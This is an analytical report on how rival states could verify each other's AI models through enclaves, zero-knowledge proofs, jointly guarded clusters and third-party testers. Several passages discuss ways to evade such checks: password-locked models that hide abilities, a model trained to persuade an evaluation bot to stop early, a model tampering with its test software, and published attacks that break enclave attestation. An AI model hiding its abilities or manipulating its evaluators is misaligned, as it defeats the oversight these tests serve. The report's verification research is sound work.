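| Radiation detectors | Exercises, tools and fine-tuning | Poorly, because the detectors are standard equipment and A's methods are secret |
| More than 2 kg of plutonium | More than 60% of exercises solved | Partly, because the score depends on effort |
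| Reference warhead | The model that B has declared | Very well for checking identity |
| Certified plutonium samples | Models whose full ability A already knows | Fairly well |

A barrier for AI would be a sealed computer. B would load its weights, A would load its exercises, and the computer would fine-tune the model, run the exercises and show a red light if the score was above 60%. A and B could also copy the AVNG's two modes. They could first run the computer in open mode on a model whose weights anyone can download and read every attempt. Then they could switch to secure mode for B's model and see only the light.

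This would remove B's engineers from the test, so they couldn't deliberately make a weak effort. But the computer would have to follow a fixed protocol, and in secure mode nobody could spot a broken tool by reading the model's attempts. The engineers who built the American prototypes also struggled with faults they couldn't see.

The computer would also have to protect two secrets, B's weights and A's exercises, while the AVNG had to protect only one. B would want to inspect the exercises for anything that might smuggle out the weights, but A would want to keep the exercises hidden. Random selection wouldn't help, because it relies on inspecting a spare copy.

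A single light reveals very little about B's model if the limit stays fixed. If A could choose a new limit for each test, it could halve the range of possible scores each time and find the exact score out of 1,000 in ten tests.

### Where the comparison fails

A warhead's mass and yield don't depend on how hard anyone tries to measure them. Counting neutrons for four times as long only halves the random error in the inspectors' estimate. Two competent teams measuring the same plutonium should therefore agree within a known margin, but they may get very different scores when testing the same AI model.

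Uranium is a slightly closer parallel. The gamma rays from uranium-235 are so easy to shield that some machines fire neutrons at an object to provoke a stronger signal. Fine-tuning similarly brings out an ability that a model might not otherwise show. Physicists can calculate how strong the neutron source has to be for a given thickness of shielding, but nobody can yet calculate how much fine-tuning is enough.

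A failed measurement also has opposite effects in the two settings. Warhead inspectors check that plutonium is present, so a dead detector shows a red light and the host has to explain why, whereas A checks that an ability is absent, so a broken tool gives B a pass. The AVNG had to pass a calibration with known radioactive sources before it would measure anything. A's sealed computer should likewise have to bring out the hidden skill of a password-locked model before it tests B's model. This would catch a broken tool, but not a method that works on the practice model and fails on B's.

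Copies of a model are easier to match than warheads. A template test for warheads has to allow for small manufacturing differences between warheads of the same type, but copies of a model are identical, so A and B can compare the copies' fingerprints. Somebody still has to test the declared model's abilities at least once. B could also make the fingerprints stop matching by changing a single weight, even if the change made no practical difference to the model.

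The golden warhead problem also applies to AI, because B could declare a weak model and use a strong one. A could use the nuclear remedy by randomly choosing servers that run B's AI and comparing their fingerprints with the declared model's. But B could load the declared model onto a server when the inspectors arrived and replace it when they left, which would be much harder to do with the warhead on a missile.

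After a warhead passes inspection, inspectors can seal its container and track it until the host dismantles the weapon. A convincing dummy may also require a good deal of real plutonium. If A sealed the drive that held the tested model, B could still keep another copy, fine-tune it for intrusion and run it the same day. A would therefore need to check the computers that run B's models as well as the sealed drive.

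That could take a long time to arrange. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The AVNG took more than eleven years from the experts' first work in December 1997 to the demonstration at Sarov. Luke attributes part of the delay to budgets and policymakers. But the AVNG had to measure only three properties of a metal that physicists had studied for half a century.

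## Can secure hardware keep both the weights and the test secret?

A and B would need a sealed computer, and something close to it is already on the market. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area of a computer that the computer's operator should not be able to read. Cloud companies rent enclaves to customers who don't want the company to see their data. In the grid test, A and B would both be customers, and only the agreed result would leave the enclave.

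### How an enclave works

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties who don't trust each other can share an enclave. For A and B, it would go like this:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. From these the chip derives a private key for signing statements, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
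2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything the enclave puts in memory. An operator who reads the memory sees only scrambled data.
3. The software loads in layers, from the firmware up to the test program, and each layer calculates a hash of the next one before handing over control. Engineers call this measuring the software.
4. The chip signs a report that contains all the hashes, which is called attestation. The report also includes a random number chosen by whoever asked for it, to show that it isn't an old report, and a public key that the enclave has just created.
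5. A and B each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. If everything matches, they use the enclave's public key to open encrypted connections, and only then does B send its weights and A its exercises.
6. The program runs the test, releases the result and shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key.

A and B can learn little from a hash unless they know which software produced it. They therefore need reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, bit for bit. A's engineers can then read the code, compile it themselves and calculate the hash they should see. They can't do this for the chip maker's lowest layers of code, which are secret, so both states have to trust the maker for those.

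Attestation also can't show that the agreed software is correct. It proves only which code the machine loaded, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's enclaves, points out. If the test program has a bug that leaks weights, the hashes will still match.

B may not want A to read the code that runs its model, and A may not want B to read its scoring code. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection.

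### Three trials

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran it in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British institute now called AISI. They tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset, using an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

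A year later, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chips. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits per weight to make it fit, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. It answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, while the uncompressed model answered 58.9%. The compression and a shorter context probably explain most of that gap, since the compressed model scored about the same outside the enclave. The gap would matter to A, because a model that B had to compress for the test could pass when the full version would fail.

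The most realistic trial used a model that its owner wanted to protect. Google DeepMind announced the trial in August 2026 in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Two outside groups tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI, an American nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the AILuminate benchmark on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

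| Trial | What it kept secret, and from whom | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot | Nothing of value, since the model and the questions were public stand-ins | The outside researcher could see the model's architecture |
| Attestable Audits | Nothing of value, though the design would hide weights from the auditor and questions from the developer | Both sides had to trust Amazon |
| Double-blind evaluation | Gemini's weights from both testers; the prompts and answers from Google DeepMind | Nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or reproduce the builds |

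Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the double-blind trial. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would run without inspection. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds because these needed Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report. Google owned the model, ran the computers and helped to confirm that the computers could be trusted. AVERI could accept Google in all three roles, but A could hardly accept B in them.

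The report says using an enclave slows a model by less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the trial. Other measurements vary widely. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that an enclave on the newer H200 reduced a model's output rate by 35% to 63% in some settings, and by less when the chip handled many requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss on the still newer B200 of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. Even a 63% loss would only make a test take about 2.7 times as long. But if A and B limited the test by hours, a badly configured enclave would weaken it, so they should set the limit in tokens.

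### Fine-tuning inside an enclave

All three trials gave a model a fixed set of questions. There seems to be no public case of two parties using an enclave to fine-tune a model that one of them wanted to hide. Schnabl and colleagues mention fine-tuning only as a step their design could support. Asad and Grunseid did train models in an enclave, so the hardware can do it, but they were measuring speed, and their work involved no second party with secrets.

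Computing power is the first obstacle. If B's model has a trillion weights at one byte each, holding them takes at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training all the weights with a common method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or roughly 200 H100s. Methods that train only a small add-on need far fewer. Early H100 enclaves covered only one chip at a time. The B200 can encrypt the links between chips, but Asad and Grunseid used a single machine, and Trask and colleagues name multi-machine clusters as their next step. The 2024 pilot's report warns that in a large cluster the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model.

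In an intrusion test, the model also has to send commands to a replica of a grid operator's network, but the enclave's rules are meant to stop code from contacting other computers. A would have to put the whole replica inside the enclave, or in a second enclave with an encrypted link to the first. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could suit cyber tests well, because a model that tampered with its test software or its own weights would change the hash, and the machine would stop. That would work only if the software kept recomputing the hash during the test, since the usual hashes describe what was loaded at the start. The check would also have to allow fine-tuning, which changes the weights on purpose.

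Adaptive testing is harder to do on secure hardware, because A's experts would need to read the model's attempts. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that specifying in advance what code testers may run and what they may see would be very complex. They suggest that the two states instead build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that would fine-tune the model, run repeated experiments and release only a conclusion. They guess that AI systems could do such confidential work within one to four years of serious effort, provided the systems are trustworthy and hard to manipulate. B could manipulate the bot, for instance, by training its model to write messages during the test that persuade the bot to give up early.

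Enclaves are much better at disposing of the model that a successful test produces, which has been trained to break into power grids. If the training ran on B's ordinary machines, B could keep that model, and with it the benefit of A's methods. In an enclave, the model becomes unreadable when the chip destroys the memory key, unless the agreed program has saved a copy elsewhere.

Whoever launches the enclave can still switch it off. B might do this when a test is going badly and blame a power cut. A and B could agree to repeat an interrupted test once and to count a second interruption as a failure.

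### How much can the answers reveal?

Even a perfect enclave must release some information in its answers. If it gives k answers of at most b bits each, the answers can form at most 2^(k×b) different combinations, so A learns at most k × b bits from them.

A pass or fail is one bit. Twenty such tests therefore reveal at most 20 bits, while a model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion. For full transcripts, take 10,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens each. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits, so:

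- b = 50,000 × 16.6 = 830,000 bits per attempt
- k × b = 10,000 × 830,000 = 8.3 billion bits, or about one gigabyte

That is only about 0.1% of the size of the weights, so the transcripts could not contain a copy of the model. They would still be useful to A, because distillation needs far less data than a full copy. The bound limits how much A learns, but even a single bit could be valuable if it showed that B's model can exploit a particular secret flaw.

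A also writes the tests, and could write one that passes or fails depending on the first digit of a chosen weight. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreed program let A's code run the model but not read individual weights. B can further protect the weights by limiting the number of tests.

The bound covers only the answers that A and B have agreed to release. If A can see to the nearest second when a one-day test ends, the 86,400 possible times carry up to 16.4 bits, far more than the verdict. The enclave should therefore announce every result at a fixed hour. An error message can also reveal information, because pass, fail and error together carry up to 1.6 bits.

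### Is the tested model the one in use?

A also needs to know that B uses the model it submitted. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which the test enclave hashes the weights and the code that runs them, and the chip signs the hash. B's working servers do the same, and A compares the two hashes, so B must run its deployed model in enclaves too. Schnabl and colleagues designed a stricter version, in which every reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the model's test result.

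Matching hashes show only that what they cover is the same. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a company could secretly change behind a model's public interface, including its hidden instructions and how long it reasons before answering. Song worries about companies that save money by giving customers less than they paid for. B would have the opposite motive, to let the model reason briefly during the test and at length afterwards. The hash therefore has to cover settings and instructions as well as weights. It still won't cover a scaffold on another computer that sends the model one small request after another.

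Any change to the weights breaks the match, so Scher and Thiergart suggest secure records that could show that one model is a slightly altered version of another. But even a small change can be harmful, since a little fine-tuning was enough to unlock the password-locked models.

Even with a genuine report, A can be wrong about which machine it is talking to. SC Media UK describes a flaw that researchers found in 2026, in which a user checks a legitimate server but sends encrypted data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. A could reveal its exercises this way, or believe it was checking B's working servers when it was checking one legitimate machine that B kept for the purpose.

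### Would rival states trust the chips?

An enclave protects its users only if the chip maker and the computer's operator don't work together against them. The three trials used chips or enclaves from Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon, all of them American. Baker and colleagues list China's Huawei among the companies that have built or announced similar features for AI chips.

Suppose the United States is testing a Chinese model. If the test runs on American chips, Beijing has to believe that Washington could not get the signing keys from the manufacturers or have them add a hidden weakness, because either could expose the weights. If it runs on Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre, Washington has to worry that Beijing could read the test exercises in the same way, or forge the result. Running the test on both kinds of chip would make the result more believable, because each government could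 rely on the attestation it trusted. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, it would also make the weights and exercises less safe, because a break in either system would expose them.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could keep out a well-resourced state. Nvidia did not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks, and AI chips have not had enough real-world testing to justify confidence in them. If the flaws cannot be fixed, they think it could take several years before states can be sure even that a test used the right model and leaked nothing. Baker and colleagues give some of the reasons. Security features can slow a chip down or delay its release, and manufacturers seldom invite leading outside experts to attack their designs. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclaves and related security technology. Outsiders also struggle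 to check Nvidia's enclaves because they have proprietary components and undocumented functions, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

Researchers have broken these protections several times since those doubts were published. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. It works because the memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. The team recovered secret signing keys with less than $1,000 of equipment. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also defeated the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips, which depends on the processor beside them. Intel (2025) responded that its enclaves are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

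Two attacks from 2026 needed no physical device. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at ETH Zurich found a flaw in AMD's system that let a malicious operator read protected memory and forge attestation reports. A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that software alone could extract a root signing secret from the first generation of AMD chips with this kind of enclave. Mistakes in the surrounding software can be just as damaging. The security company Trail of Bits audited an enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI features, and its write-up, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), warns that any input the system doesn't measure can become a vulnerability. Meta fixed the problems before launch.

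Manufacturers can often repair software flaws, but fixing the weakness behind TEE.fail requires new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that such attacks are harder in a well-guarded data centre, because somebody has to install a device there. This is reassuring for a company that rents computers from a reputable cloud provider, but if the data centre belongs to B, the most likely attacker is B itself, which also employs the guards.

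A and B do have one advantage over the wider industry, because a test needs few chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, 200 chips for a test would cost $6 million, so A and B could afford enough spares to use random selection, as with the warhead detectors. Random selection would help against tampering with individual devices or chips, but not against a weakness in their design.

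### Replacing trust with proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs, the idea behind the neutron test for warheads, could remove the need to trust a chip maker. B would publish a commitment to its weights, much like the hashes of A's exercises, and run the model on its own computers. With each answer, B would send a proof that the answer came from those weights, and A could check the proof without seeing the weights.

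Making the proofs is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B, but only 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The most efficient full system that Song knew of in November 2026 needed 71 to 93 times as long as a fast eight-chip server takes to read the same input. Song's method saves work by checking random parts of the computation, and took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. At its standard setting, it also accepts an answer when just under half of the computation is wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

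According to *Beyond Training* (2026), such proofs cost orders of magnitude too much for commercial use with leading models, and none of the four vendors it examined offers them. But a state can spend far more on an occasional test than a company can on every customer. At 388 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 attempts would take one chip about 45 days. For a model a hundred times larger, 1,000 chips would need about four and a half days if proving time rose in proportion to the model's size. Proofs of long attempts would take many times longer, so A would probably ask for proofs of only a random sample, chosen after B had handed over all the answers.

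Proofs about training are improving too. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) reports a method that produces a certificate for a training run's outcome in 41 to 59 seconds and checks it in less than half a second, for a much larger model than earlier systems could handle. Its benchmarks used synthetic numbers instead of a real training run. If the method works in practice, B could one day prove that it trained its model on exactly the examples A supplied.

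However, B has to know the exercises to run them and make the proof. A zero-knowledge proof can therefore keep B's weights secret from A, but it can't keep A's test secret from B.

### A room that both sides guard

A jointly inspected cluster would protect both secrets through physical security. Baker and colleagues describe a design that amounts to one room inside another. A supplies, secures and operates the computers in the inner room, so it knows they do what they should. B controls the outer room and everything that passes through it. It blocks network cables and radio signals, searches people for storage devices as they leave, and lets out only the agreed results. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly describes data centres with no outside connection that would release only minimal statements of compliance.

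This arrangement suits worst-case testing better than an enclave does, because A's experts could fine-tune the model, read its attempts and change their approach as often as they liked. Scher and Thiergart also think that inspectors in a data centre both sides trust may be the better choice when a test needs this much access.

A and B might not need to agree on a brand of chip. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, relies on repeating computations and cross-checking the results, along with physical monitoring. In the grid test, A's and B's computers could run the same exercises side by side, and a mismatch could show that something was wrong with one of them. Two kinds of chip would then receive each secret, but the risk is lower because neither can send anything out of the room. Different chips also round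 numbers slightly differently, and a small difference early in a long attempt can lead the model to take very different actions. The two sides would need to control for that before treating a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

Neither state could take its equipment home afterwards, because the computers would have held both the weights and the exercises. The two states would probably have to jointly destroy the memory and storage. At $30,000 a chip, the loss would be small for a government.

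People are harder to deal with. A's experts would leave knowing how B's model is built and which training methods worked on it, and searching them at the door wouldn't reveal what they had learned. B's guards would want to watch the experts' screens to check for copying, and would see A's exercises. A and B could leave more of the work to an evaluations bot, or use fewer experts for a shorter time, but a smaller or more hurried team would find less.

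No cluster that both sides can physically secure seems to exist yet. Harack and colleagues include a mutually verified data centre in a scheme that they think could be ready within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues still list building even small clusters of this kind as an unsolved problem.

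## Could a third party test for both sides?

Even in a room that both states guard, A's experts work beside B's model and B's guards can see A's exercises. A third party could keep the rivals apart. A and B would each give it their test methods in confidence, and its staff would test both models and tell each government only whether the other's model had passed. Unlike B's own engineers, the testers would have no reason to go easy on B's model.

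A neutral state or an international body could test for both sides, or A and B could staff a joint team. On a joint team, each side's experts would see the other's methods unless they worked in separate groups.

A third party could also run a stronger test than either rival. If it has both sides' methods, its best score will be at least as high as the best score either side could get alone. Suppose the limit is 60%, and B's model scores 55% with A's methods and 63% with B's own. The model would pass if A ran the test, even though B's engineers could push it over the limit the next day, but it would fail if the third party ran the test with both sets of methods.

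B has some reason to give the third party its methods, because it wants A's model to face a hard test. But the third party would use the same methods on both models. If B's model is close to the limit, B could lose more from a hard test than it gains, and would probably withhold its best methods.

### How chemical inspectors protect a factory's secrets

The main precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons stores. OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that at some plants they take samples to check for the absence of undeclared "scheduled" chemicals, meaning those on the treaty's lists. This is closer to the grid test than the work of warhead inspectors, who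 check that plutonium is present.

Plant owners have legitimate secrets, so the treaty provides for "managed access". The most detailed rules for this cover challenge inspections, which one member can demand at a site in another. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to listed chemicals. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way. Under a similar rule, B could refuse to let testers see inside its model but would have to offer something else, such as an interface for fine-tuning. Nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

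The inspectors' equipment can also hide information. It separates a sample into its chemicals, breaks each one into fragments and compares the pattern with a database. The OPCW can run it in a "restricted" mode without the general chemical libraries, so that it reports listed chemicals but does not identify a company's secret ingredients. This information barrier is used under a treaty, whereas the warhead machines never were. Inspectors still had not officially collected a sample from any site by May 2003, according to Science & Technology Review (2003), and sampling at industrial plants began only in 2006.

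A machine that checks only for listed chemicals can miss a new poison. The OPCW database grew to cover more than 5,000 scheduled chemicals, but the organisation's scientific advisers said it also needed data on relevant unscheduled ones. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, from a family that the treaty didn't list until 2020. A fixed set of intrusion exercises could also miss a kind of attack that B's model had learned but nobody had thought to include.

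### Blind tests and split samples

Inspectors can also send samples to outside laboratories. At least two laboratories must analyse each sample, and the host can keep a portion to check their work. The OPCW sends control samples along with the real ones, so the laboratories don't know which samples are real.

Laboratories qualify through proficiency tests, in which they have to find chemicals that the organisers have hidden in samples. Swissinfo describes a test that gave 19 institutes two weeks to identify every relevant chemical. Qualified laboratories normally have to requalify every calendar year. One that fails may lose its status, at least temporarily, and receives no real samples during that time. OPCW (2026) reports that 29 laboratories in 24 countries were on the list after the 58th test.

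A and B could examine a third party's testers in much the same way. A coordinator would give the testers five models without saying which one was B's and which were password-locked models of known ability. Because the testers wouldn't know when a real result was at stake, this could measure their effort as well as their skill, unlike the practice model in a host-run test. However, experienced testers might recognise a leading model from its answers within minutes.

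Splitting the sample is harder, because a second copy of the weights would give thieves a second target. Two teams could instead test one copy in turn. If each team had a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 9% of the time. Teams trained on the same guidelines would tend to miss the same things, so the chance of both missing it would probably be higher.

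Chemical laboratories can also share their methods with less risk than AI testers can. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes a network whose members exchange methods and develop new ones together. Finding a better way to detect a nerve agent does little to help anyone make one, but a better method for eliciting a model's hacking ability also improves the next model.

Governments may reject a result even when the laboratory work is careful. In the Salisbury case, the laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that it had put a chemical related to BZ in a control sample to check the laboratory's work.

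Laboratories also can't analyse what inspectors never find. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but didn't fully declare its stockpile, and it carried out several chemical attacks during its civil war. The other members suspended some of its rights in 2021, according to Ouvry, a company that makes protective equipment. Similarly, a third party couldn't test a second model that B hadn't declared unless inspectors found it.

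### Twenty years of practice for a test ban

Rivals can start the technical work before they agree on a treaty. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their earthquake records to detect nuclear explosions. The group held worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. In the first, countries mostly exchanged short summaries of each signal, with details such as when it arrived and how strong it was. By the second, they were exchanging the recordings themselves.

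The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and its monitoring system used concepts that the group had developed. Daley takes this as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but calls it an imperfect model because the work took two decades and took place within an existing arms control system.

The experts could begin early partly because they only had to find out what a network could detect. Governments would decide whether that was good enough. Similarly, before agreeing on any limit, A and B could have their testers work together on a model whose weights anyone can download.

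They would have to move much faster than the group, which took eight years to reach its first worldwide trial, because a token limit for hacking tests can go out of date in weeks. Daley suggests short cycles that the participants can revise, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises or with each country running its own in parallel.

### What the safety institutes have tested together

Friendly governments have moved faster. In 2024, their safety institutes formed an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They ran three joint exercises in nine months. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's part in these exercises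 and found no later exercise published by the network.

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Subject | One finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Much better results in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Harmful requests in ten languages, and hacking | An automated scorer disagreed with people more than 5% of the time in six languages |
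| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | One closed and one open model for fraud and data leaks, two open models for hacking | AI agents | Automated scorers disagreed with people 15% to 41% of the time |

The hacking part of the third exercise is the closest to the grid test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two open models 40 professional-level challenges and 79 easier tasks. They varied the prompts, tools, number of tokens and randomness of the models' answers. The paper doesn't list fine-tuning among the variations, although open weights would have allowed it. The institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods, so they had less reason to look for the worst case.

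Some of their results would worry A. An automated review found that in about half the runs on the easier tasks, the model tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format, which could lower its score. The institutes also found that with earlier models, extra tokens stopped helping before 1 million, but this was no longer true of the models released in November 2025.

Adan and colleagues also show that taking part in a test doesn't give an institute control over it. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran hacking tests that others had designed. A third party that used only A's exercises on B's computers would resemble the AI Office. Because A would decide what it looked for and B would control the machines, its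 neutrality would do little to make its judgement independent. For that, it would need its own exercises, its own computers and the right to repeat a test.

China takes no part in these exercises. It was not in the network at the start and set up its own body, CnAISDA (DigiChina, *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, 2025). In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions and didn't seem built to test leading models itself. Chinese authorities have since begun work on a state-led safety benchmark, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026).

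The network would be an awkward place to run tests between the United States and China even if China joined. Its American member, CAISI, intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" there, according to NIST (2026). That is normal for a government agency, but Beijing would be unlikely to consider CAISI neutral.

### Thieves, former staff and suspicious governments

A third party that held both sides' methods would be an attractive target for spies, because one break-in would yield two countries' secrets. In April 2018, while the OPCW was working on the Salisbury case, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside its headquarters.

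Where the test takes place decides which secrets are most at risk:

| Arrangement | Who newly gets a chance to copy B's weights | Who newly sees A's methods | Who decides how hard to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party uses its own data centre | The third party | The third party | The third party |
| Third party works on B's computers | Nobody | The third party and B | The third party |
| Each side tests its own model | Nobody | Nobody | B |

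A data centre that A and B built and guarded together would be safer than one the third party ran alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists such neutral centres among its options. It also describes hardware checks as especially attractive where the parties can't find an auditor they all trust. If secure enclaves could resist attacks by states well enough, they could take over much of the third party's role.

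They would not stop a tester who had spent a year using A's best training methods from remembering them when the next client was B. Allied institutes treat this movement of knowledge as a benefit, and a British agreement with Australia in May 2026 provided for staff exchanges, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. A third party would need separate teams for A and B, and long waiting periods before former testers could join a developer. But separate teams couldn't pool the two sides' methods, and pooling them was a main attraction of the design. The third party could let a few people see everything, but those people would then be very valuable to either side. The OPCW normally makes its staff leave after seven years, and a similar rule here would regularly send such people back into the job market.

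The third party would also need testers about as good as those at the best developers, and many such testers work in the United States or China. The chemical weapons treaty bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from challenge inspection teams. If A and B copied that rule, they would exclude many of the best testers. AISI has shown that a smaller country can build a strong team, but Britain is too close an American ally to be neutral.

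Other countries may find neutrality difficult too. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organisation, and nine more joined within about a month. Washington was meanwhile drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they couldn't belong to both camps, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). A neutral tester might have to come from a country that both powers had agreed not to pressure into taking sides.

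Even two American companies have struggled to arrange something similar. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's models. The plan covered only models already available to the public.

Finally, a verdict is hard to defend without explaining how it was reached. If the third party fails B's model, B will ask for an explanation, and a full one could reveal A's methods. A chemical laboratory, by contrast, can explain its analysis, and the host can repeat it on the portion of the sample it kept. Daley proposes a panel trusted by both sides that would protect the methods but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. If the model fails, the third party might also show B the moment when it shut down the replica grid, while hiding the training that made this possible. After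 a pass, A would have less to examine and would have to trust that the testers had tried hard.

### Testing in parallel

A and B could each test their own model at home and exchange only the results, so neither would have to move weights, share secret methods or find a neutral country. But B would again decide how hard to test its model, this time without A's observers in the room.

Testers from states A and B could first test the same open-weight model and compare scores. If A's testers reached 52% and B's only 31%, B's testers would be either less skilled or unwilling to show their best methods. Matching scores would show that B's testers were skilled, but not how hard they would try in later tests.

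A third party could make parallel tests more credible by repeating some of them. Suppose it picks a share r of B's models at random after B has reported its scores, and detects a weak test 80% of the time. B's overall chance of being caught is then 0.8 × r. If B gains 1 from a false pass and loses 3 if caught, as in the earlier example, cheating is no longer worthwhile once that chance exceeds 25%. The third party would therefore have to repeat just under a third of the tests, which would expose fewer models and require fewer skilled testers than repeating them all. The 80% detection rate would be hard to achieve, because the third party would usually have to draw out what B's engineers left hidden.

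## What changes when one side is far ahead?

Repeating a third of the tests would catch some weak efforts, but it wouldn't make the bargain equal if A were far ahead of B. A might have better models or testers more skilled at elicitation, or its developers might keep their weights secret while B's developers publish theirs. One country doesn't have to lead in everything, since American companies have the strongest models but the strongest ones that anyone can download are Chinese.

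If A has the better model, it has more to lose from giving B access, and it may expect to learn little from testing B's. The limit would also affect A first. If A's model can solve 66% of the intrusion exercises and B's can solve 35%, A has to withdraw its model under the 60% limit, while B gives up nothing until its model passes 60% too. But A can't ignore B's model, because even a model a year behind A's best might be able to shut down A's grid.

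If A has the better testers, it reveals more than it learns under any protocol that both sides can read. B also learns less from its own tests, because its testers can't get as close to the worst case. B's testers could fine-tune A's model on answers from B's weaker one, but in the experiment with password-locked models, answers from a weaker model never restored full performance.

### Equal access, unequal assurance

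Suppose A and B give each other the same access, a fine-tuning interface for 20 working days. If a model has the forbidden ability, A's testers would find it 90% of the time and B's testers 50% of the time. Before the tests, both states think there is an 80% chance that A's model has the ability, because it is the stronger model, and a 20% chance that B's does. Neither team finds the ability in the other's model.

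Let p be the chance that a model has the ability before the test, and d the chance that the testers would find it if it did. If testers never find an ability that isn't there, the chance that a model has it despite passing is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| | A's model, tested by B | B's model, tested by A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the ability before the test (p) | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that testers would find it (d) | 50% | 90% |
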